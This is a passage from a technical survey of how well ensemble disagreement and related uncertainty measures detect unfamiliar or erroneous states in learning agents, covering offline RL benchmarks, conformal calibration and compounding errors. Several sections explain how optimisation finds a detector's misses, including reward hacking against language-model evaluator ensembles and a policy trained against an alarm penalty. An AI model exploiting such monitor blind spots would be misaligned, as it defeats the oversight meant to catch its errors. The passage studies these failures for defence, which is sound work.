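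Disagreement largely avoids this trap. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark of exploration methods, explains that once the agent has explored the place thoroughly, the error at the television stays high but the variance among the models becomes low, because they all settle on the same average. For example, if a pixel's brightness has variance 1 and each member averages the frames in its own bootstrap sample of $n$ frames, the members' estimates differ with a variance of about $1/n$. The disagreement is about 0.25 after four frames, so noise does delay the point at which a place counts as familiar. After 100 frames the disagreement falls to about 0.01, while the squared prediction error is still about 1. A single network can also avoid the trap by learning the size of the noise along with the mean. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses such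 an estimate to stop rewarding errors that come from random dynamics.

The learned variance also makes prediction error more useful to a monitor, which can divide the squared error by the ensemble's predicted variance. At the fire door, the robot always ends up one metre from the predicted mean, and the ratio is about 1. On the waxed floor, where logged stops vary by ten centimetres, an error of one metre gives a ratio of about 100.

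### How well disagreement tracks real error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the most thorough early comparison of uncertainty measures for this purpose. Their setting was a learner that trains a policy inside a learned dynamics model and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model seems unreliable. They computed all the candidate penalties from the same kind of ensemble:

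- **Max aleatoric**, $\max_i \|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F$, is the largest noise estimate of any member. MOPO uses it.
- **Max pairwise difference**, $\max_{i,j}\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\|_2$, is the largest distance between two members' means. MOReL uses it.
- **Ensemble variance** is the total variance from the formula above, with both parts included, and **ensemble standard deviation** is its square root.
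- **Log-likelihood variance** takes a next state drawn from one member, computes its log-probability under every member, and measures how much those numbers vary.
- **Leave-one-out KL** measures how far one randomly chosen member's distribution lies from the combined distribution of the others.

The data came from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and covered two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the first test, which Lu and colleagues called "transfer", they trained the models on one dataset and evaluated them on others collected with different policies.

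Their second test was harder. A policy trained inside a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, because training favors actions with high predicted rewards, even when the predictions are wrong. Lu and colleagues trained policies in the models for 500 iterations with no penalty and kept those whose return the model overestimated most. They then ran these policies in the model, loaded every state and action into the real simulator, and compared the simulator's next states with the model's. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's true squared error, where 1 means the penalty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 means no relation.

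| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max aleatoric | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Max pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
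| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation is best or joint best in every column, though its lead over the penalties in MOPO and MOReL is small. On HalfCheetah, its score falls from 0.82 to 0.61 when the trajectories come from exploiting policies, and the other useful penalties fall by about as much. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, in which a policy optimized for high predicted reward tends to find errors that the model's uncertainty estimate misses. There was no such drop on Hopper, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

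Max aleatoric does surprisingly well for a penalty that ignores disagreement and uses only a noise estimate. The likely reason is that these simulators are deterministic, as Benechehab and colleagues point out. With no real noise to learn, a member's variance can only reflect its own errors. At the fire door, real noise would make the same penalty large for no good reason.

Lu and colleagues also tested the penalties as anomaly detectors. They labelled the 10 percent of time steps with the largest dynamics errors as anomalous and computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one (0.5 is chance). The ensemble standard deviation reached 0.90. It reached only 0.79 when they instead labelled the steps farthest from the training data, measured by the distance to the nearest logged state and action. So the penalty tracks dynamics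 errors better than unfamiliarity, and the ensemble members' predictions can agree closely at a point far from their training data.

The certainty may be justified, because a model that has learned the physics of walking can correctly predict positions that were not in its training data. Lu and colleagues suggest that such accurate predictions beyond the data may be part of why model-based methods succeed. Or the certainty may come from feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, so that a new situation looks like an old one. The first case is harmless for an agent that only needs correct predictions, but someone who wants an alarm for every basement visit can't rely on disagreement in either case.

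A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can also still raise mostly false alarms when the events are rare. For the worst 1 percent of steps, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds.

Researchers commonly trained seven models and used the best five for predictions, without giving a reason. Lu and colleagues found that no single number of models was best across tasks. Penalties based on a maximum grow as models are added, so their weight needs retuning each time, while the ensemble standard deviation changes little. Using the standard deviation as the penalty, with longer simulated trajectories and one setting for all datasets, they reached an average score of 49.0 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, 43 percent above MOPO. Because the trajectories and tuning also changed,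 the whole gain cannot be attributed to the penalty.

### How members can be wrong together

Let $y$ be the true next position in a deterministic environment. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-y)^2 \;=\; (\bar\mu-y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

The left-hand side is the members' average squared error. The right-hand side is the squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction plus the disagreement. Large disagreement therefore means that a typical member is wrong, but small disagreement doesn't show that the members are right, because the squared error of the mean can still be large.

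In every corridor the robot has logged, "forward" has moved it two metres. Three networks with the same architecture may well extend this to the north corridor and predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 metres. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.007. If the robot's wheels jam at the top of the stairs and it does not move, the squared error of the mean prediction is 4. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests uncertainty estimates for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement is calculated without comparing new inputs with the training inputs. Engineers have to check by experiment whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

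Ensemble members often agree even where their predictions are unreliable. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process graph data and found that independently trained members converged to very similar functions. Even on shifted inputs, where errors grew, using an ensemble improved the log-likelihood by less than 3 percent. The paper calls this "epistemic collapse". Scarce data can cause something similar. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that several kinds of classifier had abnormally low epistemic uncertainty when they had little training data, which is when it should be highest. The proposed remedy is to train each member with a slight bias toward a different answer, so that the members disagree until there is enough data to outweigh those biases. The problem may be worse in larger models. *Calibrating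 your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that diversity seems harder to obtain in them, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists epistemic collapse in large models among the open problems.

Ensemble disagreement can also miss errors in agents that work from camera images. Their dynamics models usually predict a compressed internal state instead of the next image, and a planner runs the model for many steps, using each prediction as the next input. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the model behind Dreamer, a well-known family of agents, on four simulated control tasks. They trained five predictors to measure disagreement, then ran the model for 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level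 seen from familiar ones, while the true error, measured by replaying the actions in the simulator and comparing body positions, kept growing.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting back towards states that were common in training, whatever the real body is doing. Similarly, a model that started with the robot in the basement might soon predict the ordinary ward corridor, where all five predictors agree. They describe their evidence for this drift as qualitative. They have firmer evidence that the model overestimated rewards on these runs, though it predicted them accurately when real observations corrected it at every step. This is a problem for pessimism, because a penalty based on disagreement would shrink just as the predicted rewards became too high. By contrast, when an ensemble that worked directly on joint positions and speeds began from unfamiliar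 starts, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar limit with five image-based models of a simulated cheetah. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the models' error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Adding a term for distance from the training data helped slightly for these five models. When Vakalis applied the same formula to two other kinds of model, however, it ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone, which had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Distance alone had correlations of 0.521 and 0.140. Disagreement was therefore the better of the two signals, although it is unreliable far from the data.

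Ensemble disagreement is also hard to interpret because its size depends on the task. A value of 0.1 may be alarming in one task and routine in another. *UNIQ* (2026), a method for offline learning, calibrates disagreement against data for this reason.

### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times the memory and computation of a single network. Several methods are designed to get the same information with less of both.

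An epinet, which Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced, is a small network attached to an ordinary one. It receives the large network's internal features together with a random vector $z$, and its output is added to the main prediction. Each value of $z$ gives a slightly different predictor, so drawing many values is like consulting many ensemble members. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting Q-value as

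$$Q(s,a,z) = \mu(s,a) + \sigma^{L}(\psi(s),a,z) + \sigma^{P}(\psi(s),a,z),$$

where $\psi(s)$ stands for the features. The part $\sigma^P$ is random and fixed, and supplies variation from the start. The part $\sigma^L$ is trainable. Where data are plentiful it can learn to offset the fixed variation, and elsewhere the variation remains.

Osband and colleagues judge such networks by their joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that the fire door is shut tomorrow. If porters shut it at random each day, the chance that it is shut ten days running is 1 in 1,024. But if the model lacks data on whether someone has locked the door for good, the chance is about 1 in 2. Only the ten-day prediction distinguishes the two cases. On this measure, networks with an epinet beat ensembles with hundreds of members while using a tiny fraction of the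 computation.

Chenreddy and Delage compared ensembles and epinets more directly in agents. Their baseline, SAC-N, trains many Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate for each action. They replaced this minimum with a rule that also accounts for how the errors for different actions are correlated, and tested the rule with an ordinary ensemble and with an epinet. On a simulated moon landing with 1,000 logged transitions, SAC-N scored 69 and both versions of the new rule scored 97, so the improvement came from the rule. The epinet made training faster. An epoch took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.56 for the ensemble with the same rule and 0.35 for SAC-N. This speed depends on a simplification that makes the epinet's output linear in $z$, so that a formula gives the variance. When they drew samples from the epinet instead, an epoch took 0.60 seconds, longer than with the ensemble.

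Another approach lets the members share most of their weights. In the design of Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, each layer has one common weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ uses

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $v_k$ and $s_k$ are two vectors that belong to that member alone. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate networks need 655,360 weights. Ten sharing members need 70,656, only 8 percent more than a single network. On 15 D4RL datasets the method averaged 83.6, against 74.4 for PBRL, an earlier method with separate Q-functions. An epoch took 17.8 seconds instead of 103, and memory use fell from 1.8 to 0.97 gigabytes. Nguyen and colleagues had also dropped PBRL's costly sampling of unfamiliar actions and updated the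 policy half as often as the Q-functions, so weight sharing explains only part of the speed-up. Sharing also carries an obvious risk, since whatever the common matrix gets wrong, all members may get wrong.

Some researchers use a single network instead of an ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that predicts the parts of the next state one after another, each given the ones before. On Hopper, the ensemble overstated its own error on familiar data, because each member's variance was already about right and the spread of the members' means was added to it. Policies trained with the single network scored far higher on three of four datasets (67 against 14 on one) and about the same on the fourth. Benechehab and colleagues used only three random seeds per result, and warn that a couple of lucky seeds can decide such comparisons.

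*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) trains a single model to predict the variance of an infinitely large ensemble directly, without training any of the ensemble's members. The method is based on a theory of how very wide networks learn. Disagreement in an infinite ensemble has no sampling error, but the members can still agree on a wrong answer, because adding members does not remove an error they all share.

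## Why an agent's own actions make detection harder

Ensemble disagreement is least reliable far from the training data, and an agent's own policy determines how far from that data it goes. An image classifier, by contrast, does not affect which image it sees next. The argument that detection is harder for an agent than for a classifier starts from this difference. It has five premises: the policy chooses the detector's inputs, small errors compound, optimisation can push the policy towards novel inputs that the detector misses, scores within an episode depend on each other, and an alarm can come after an irreversible step. Each premise is true of some agents but faces a serious objection, and much of the argument does not apply if the policy is frozen before deployment.

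### The policy chooses the inputs

Suppose engineers test a detector on logs from the hospital's old controller and find that it errs at 0.1 percent of steps. They then install a new policy that takes different routes. The 0.1 percent is an average over the old visitation distribution $d^D$, but the detector now has to work on states from $d^\pi$. Let $\ell(s,a)$ be 1 where the detector errs and 0 elsewhere. As long as the logs cover everything the new policy does, the new error rate is

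$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\,\ell(s,a)\right].$$

If the new policy visits some states 20 times as often as the old controller did, the error rate could rise to 2 percent. If it enters the north corridor, the ratio is infinite and the old test puts no limit on the error rate. Ross and Bagnell (2010) noted in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learned policy influences the inputs on which it is later tested, so the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution fails. Mittag and colleagues make the same point about detectors.

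The best reply is that a new policy changes how often each state and action occurs, but not what follows a given action in a given state. Braking from 1 metre per second takes 0.4 metres whichever policy gives the command. A detector that scores the next state given the state and action therefore relies on $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which need not change with the policy. Mittag and colleagues measured a small but consistent gain from including actions.

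This reply has limits. Even if the true dynamics stay the same everywhere, a model learned from logs is accurate only in situations the logs cover or where it happens to generalise well. The dynamics can also change because people react to robots. If nurses learn that a robot running the new policy always gives way, they will start to step in front of it, and the same state and action will lead to a different next state. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) belongs to a line of research that handles such cases by letting the dynamics, $p_\pi$, and the reward, $r_\pi$, depend on the deployed policy.

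Engineers can also remove the cause of the problem by testing the detector on supervised trips under the new policy. That test remains valid until the policy or the world changes.

### Small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell showed how a low error rate on the expert's states can turn into a high cost in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps (they write $T$, which already stands for the dynamics here), each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's at step $t$ in states the expert reaches, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $H$ steps.

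Until its first mistake, the learner has acted exactly like the expert, so it has met the same states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and nothing in its training limits what it does there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $H-t+1$ steps. Writing $J$ for the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ for the expert,

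$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1) \;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

If the inputs did not depend on the learner's actions, the expected cost of its mistakes would be at most $H\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the robot loses 0.1 steps on average if its inputs are independent, and up to 10 under the compounding bound. It reaches the bound if all its mistakes fall on the first step. One trip in ten then starts with a wrong turn and loses all 100 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly and the robot never recovers from one, the average loss is 4.9 steps, 49 times the figure for independent inputs. About 90 percent of trips then have no mistakes, and the rest lose about 51 steps each. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives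 examples in which the loss does grow quadratically with $H$.

The theorem is about policies, but it matters for detectors too. An engineer who tests a detector only on the expert's trips learns nothing about its error rate after the first wrong turn, when the hospital needs it most. Compounding also makes a working detector more valuable. If a monitor detects the mistake within five steps and hands over to an expert who can recover without further loss, the loss is at most $5H\varepsilon$, or 0.5 steps instead of 10.

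The premise is weakest when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action never adds more than $u$ to the expert's loss in finishing the task, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. A robot that can always get back on course within three steps loses at most 0.3 steps per trip at the same error rate. They proposed a training method called DAgger to make $\varepsilon$ small on those states. DAgger lets the learner act, records what the expert would have done in each state the learner reaches, adds these answers to the data and retrains. It requires an expert during training, which an offline learner doesn't have.

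Even without such help, quadratic growth is less common than the theorem suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without interaction, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it can disappear when the learner uses one rule for all time steps instead of a separate rule for each. They train the policy to maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic and is one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere on a trip is of order $\log|\Pi|/n$ after $n$ recorded trips, however long the trips are. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 trips, this is about 0.7 percent, up to a constant factor.

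Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss does not depend on the length of the trip if the reward is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. With a reward at every step, the bound grows linearly with the length. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the horizon. These results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, because Foster and colleagues instead calculate how well the learner does with a given amount of data. The loss can still grow quadratically when the expert acts at random.

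The error can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the growth as $2^H$, or $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for a policy that accurately predicts $k$ actions at a time. Over 20 steps, the growth factor is about a million for a policy that predicts one action at a time and 1,296 for one that accurately predicts five.

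These are worst cases, and the effects measured on robot tasks are milder. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors mattered a lot with only 100 demonstrations, the smallest dataset tested, but were a secondary factor with moderate or large amounts of data. So the premise is strongest for an agent that has little logged data and whose mistakes are hard to undo.

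### Optimisation seeks out the misses

Suppose a planner searches for routes inside a learned dynamics model, and a detector vetoes any plan that looks unfamiliar. Among the candidates are 500 plans that look profitable but are in fact bad. The detector misses 1 percent of bad plans. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability that at least one bad plan gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993,$$

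and about five get through on average. A detector that catches 99 percent of bad plans will therefore almost always let the planner have one.

This result depends on the independence assumption. If the 500 plans are ten groups of 50 near-copies, and the detector treats all the plans in a group alike, the probability that it misses at least one falls to $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or just under 10 percent. The average number of missed plans is still five, but the detector now misses them in groups of 50.

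A second assumption, that the detector misses plans at random, makes the detector look more reliable than it is. The detector and the dynamics model usually learn from the same logs and may well be wrong in the same places. If neither distinguishes the north corridor from an ordinary one, the plan through it looks profitable and familiar for the same reason, and the detector is more likely to miss the plans the planner ranks highest than an average plan. Lu and colleagues found a drop in correlation on HalfCheetah when policies had exploited the model, as one would expect if the errors are shared.

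Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out the theory for ensembles of judges that score a language model's answers, and the mathematics carries over to other ensembles. Split each member's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ members share and a part $u_j$ of its own, all independent of one another. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j).$$

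Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal an error they all share, as when three networks agreed about the north corridor, and neither does any other statistic computed from the scores alone. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that member's error, so raising the quality and lowering every error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a good answer from one that every member overrates. Adding members helps little when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than two.

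A search over $K$ candidates exploits whatever error remains. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is roughly the variance of the ensemble mean's error and any constant offset is left out. That is 3.5 standard deviations for 500 candidates and 5.3 for a million, so searching 2,000 times as many candidates raises the bound by only about half. The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same tail condition, with the same $v$, given everything observed so far, which is not the case once the search has learned where the errors are.

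In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. Reward models predict how highly people would rate a text, and these 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. When the researchers optimised a language model against one of them, the others increasingly disagreed with it, so an ensemble caught many of the errors that only one member made. Ensembles worked best when their members differed from the first stage of training onward. But all the members shared some mistakes, and optimisation amplified those. Language models tuned for good summaries wrote overlong ones, while those tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

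There are two good objections to this premise. First, it applies only when something is searching over possible actions or plans. A policy that has stopped learning and just reacts to its camera does not try out 500 plans. Second, an imperfect filter still improves the odds. Suppose one good plan looks as profitable as the 500 bad ones, the detector never rejects it, and the planner picks at random from the plans that remain. Without the detector, the planner picks the good plan once in 501 tries. With the detector, it picks the good plan about once in five tries, assuming the detector's misses are independent.

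### One threshold, many steps

A monitor on a running robot checks a new score at every step. Suppose normal scores cross its threshold 0.1 percent of the time and a trip lasts 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm on a trip is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39 percent. Lowering that probability to 5 percent would require a per-step false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000.

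Scores on neighbouring steps are not independent, because the robot is still in much the same place. In an extreme case, the score might stay constant for blocks of 50 steps. A trip would then contain only ten independent scores, and the probability of a false alarm on a trip would fall to 1 percent. With the same false-alarm rate per step, an average trip still contains half a false-alarm step, but the false alarms come in long runs on a few trips, so porters have to respond on fewer trips.

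An agent's false-alarm rate is harder to measure than a classifier's because steps within the same trip are correlated. Ten thousand independent photographs are enough to estimate a classifier's rate to within 1.4 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand steps from 20 trips may contain little more information than 20 independent observations, which would give a margin of 30 percentage points at the same confidence level.

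Normal scores can also drift during an episode, as Mittag and colleagues found. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.025 percent over the first 400 steps of a trip and 0.4 percent over the last 100, when the robot is docking. The average is still 0.1 percent, but four out of five false alarms occur during docking, and the threshold makes alarms harder to trigger than necessary in the earlier steps.

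An engineer can solve most of this by treating a whole trip as one observation. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, do this for robots that must predict how others will move. They record the largest prediction error on each of $K$ test trips and set the threshold at the $\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these maxima. With 99 trips and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. If the trips are independent and the next one comes from the same distribution, the probability that its largest error exceeds the threshold is at most 5 percent, no matter how strongly the steps within it are correlated or how much they drift.

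This remedy needs at least 999 test trips to limit false alarms to one in 1,000 trips. The threshold must be high enough for the most difficult moment of a trip, so the detector will miss small faults at easy moments. The remedy also assumes that the next trip comes from the same policy as the test trips, so it fails when the policy changes.

### The alarm may come too late

Prediction error is available only after a step, so a robot at the top of the stairs is already falling when the error becomes large. Averaging scores over several steps reduces false alarms but adds to the delay. In OOD-RL-Bench, eight detectors took between 49 and 272 steps on average to raise an alarm after a fault began, when only 334 steps remained in the episode. The slowest detector was also the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score seen on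 normal validation data, which kept false alarms rare but made it slow.

A classifier's detector can examine a photograph before anybody acts on the label, so a classifier does not have this problem in the same form. But an agent has options that a classifier lacks. It can compute ensemble disagreement for a planned action before taking it, look around before it moves, and watch what its last action did. It can also go slowly or back out. If an alarm takes three steps, a robot that covers two metres per step needs six metres of safe floor, but at half a metre per step it needs only one and a half. This problem is therefore fatal only where a single step cannot be undone and the signs of danger appear only after it.

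### Classifiers face feedback too

The contrast between agents and classifiers is also less sharp than the argument assumes. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will miss their appointments, and staff phone the ones at highest risk. Many of them then turn up, so the predictions change the outcomes they were supposed to forecast. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, a model is performatively stable when it is the best model for the data it brings about:

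$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A model is stable if retraining it on the latest data would not change it. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. Broadly, changes to the model must not shift the data too much, and the loss must have a well-defined minimum. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that without such conditions a single stable model may not exist, or may be intractable to find. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, covers generative models that train on their own output, for which retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

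Selection against a detector also happens outside RL agents. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, people change their own data to get a better decision, as when loan applicants learn what raises a credit score. An attacker who alters a photograph until a detector accepts it searches in the same way as the planner with 500 bad plans. An agent differs in that the feedback occurs many times within a single run, often before anyone can retrain anything.

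### Calibrating when the data choose the next input

Statisticians have tried to keep the guarantees of held-back test data even when a learner chooses its own test inputs. Their main tool is conformal prediction, the method behind the threshold of Binny and Dixit. It turns any model's prediction into a set of plausible answers that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. In the basic version, an engineer computes the model's error on each held-back case and finds a threshold that is at least as large as about 90 percent of those errors. The set for a new case contains every answer that would keep the error at or below that threshold. The method assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely.

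A new policy breaks this assumption. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee for inputs from a new but fixed distribution. They weighted each old case by the ratio of its input's new probability to its old one. Suppose 90 of 100 logged trips went east and 10 went south, and the new policy chooses each corridor half the time. An eastern trip gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and a southern trip a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The threshold is then a weighted percentile.

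The new trip also has a weight, and since its error is unknown, the method treats that error as possibly infinite. If the new trip goes south, its weight is 5 out of a total of 105, which is within a 10 percent allowance for error. If only one of the 100 logged trips had gone south, the new trip would have a third of the total weight, and the method would return the set of all possible answers because there would be too little data on southbound trips.

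In this example, the new policy is fixed in advance, but usually it is learned from the logs. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this dependence on the logs feedback covariate shift. In their definition, the training input-label pairs are drawn independently from one distribution. The training data $D$ then determine a new input distribution, with density $\tilde p_{X;D}$. The test input is drawn from this new distribution, but its label follows the same rule as before, $P_{Y \mid X}$. For a robot, the input could be a state and action and the label the next state, so keeping $P_{Y \mid X}$ fixed means that the dynamics stay the same when the policy changes.

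The weight of a case with input $x$ is now

$$v(x;D) = \frac{\tilde p_{X;D}(x)}{p_X(x)},$$

but the data in this formula differ from case to case. For each old case, the method supposes that this case had been the test case and the test case had been in the training data. It then works out what input distribution the learner would have chosen. With these weights, the guarantee of 90 percent holds exactly as before, for any number of data points and any model.

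To use the method, an engineer must know or estimate both input densities and be able to work out what the learner would have done with slightly different data. The training inputs must cover everything the learner might choose, and the rule from inputs to labels must not change. In general, the calculation requires training a new model for every training example and every candidate label. With plenty of data, the engineer can reduce the computation by training on one part and calibrating on the other. Fixing the first part also fixes the policy, so the simpler weights of Tibshirani and colleagues are enough.

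Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on protein design, where the conditions hold unusually well because the designer chooses both distributions. In one test, a model trained on 96 to 384 measured examples proposed variants of a fluorescent protein. The sets contained the true brightness at least 90 percent of the time, as required, and at most 92.4 percent. But when the model had little training data and the search strongly favored high predicted brightness, many sets spanned the whole range of possible values. In another test, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17 percent of the designs from the most aggressive search got sets of infinite size, which satisfied the guarantee but gave no information about those designs.

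An agent that acts over many steps meets a further difficulty. The probability of a whole trip is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the dynamics, and if the dynamics are unchanged, they cancel in the ratio between two policies:

$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

An engineer who knows the old policy $\pi_0$ can compute the weights without a model of the building. But a ratio of 1.1 per step grows to about 13,800 over 100 steps, and a single logged trip can then outweigh all the others. The method works best when the policy change is small or the task is short.

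In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that an agent's action probabilities are known. They also warn against estimating the risk of many candidate policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe. This selection favours policies whose risk is underestimated, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse and voids the guarantee.

Their own method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. It begins with the strictest limit and loosens it step by step, accepting a limit only if that limit and every stricter one kept the calibrated risk within the user's tolerance. In their tests, which included medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, moderate risk control sometimes improved performance because the agent wasted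 fewer attempts on designs that could not work. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) had already extended the weighting to several rounds of feedback.

When people react to the agent, the rule mapping inputs to labels also changes, so the weights are no longer enough. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly. A robot measures its prediction errors around people, keeps a safety margin of that size, and repeats this after people adapt. Suppose people's reaction makes each new margin equal to 0.5 metres plus 0.4 times the last one. Starting from zero, the margins are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.78 metres, and they settle at 0.83. If the factor were 1.2, they would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit prove convergence when the corresponding factor is below 1. In simulations with two or three moving agents, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other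 conformal methods.

Even when this kind of method converges, the rounds before convergence have no guarantee, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) provides a guarantee for each round by adding to the threshold an allowance for how far the errors could shift after the update. This requires a known limit on how strongly the errors respond to a change of policy.

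### Which premises hold where

The argument is weakest for a fixed policy that engineers have tested by running it. The test trips come from the same distribution as later trips and already include the effects of compounding errors. Selection has little effect because optimisation is no longer searching for cases the detector misses. Some effect can remain if the policy learned during training to exploit errors in a dynamics model that the detector shares. OOD-RL-Bench tests detectors under these favourable conditions, with one fixed policy, so its results are weak evidence about agents that optimise against a detector.

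A policy trained against the detector is the opposite case. Suppose engineers subtract a penalty from the reward for every alarm. The robot can then reduce the penalty by staying in familiar places, as intended, or by finding unfamiliar places that the detector misses. Freezing the policy after training does not help, because it has already learned ways to avoid alarms. Even a policy with frozen weights can search for new ones if it plans at every step and discards plans that the detector flags.

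| Premise | Frozen policy, tested by running it | New policy, known only from old logs | Policy or planner optimised against the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy chooses the inputs | No new shift unless the world changes | Holds in full | Holds again after every update |
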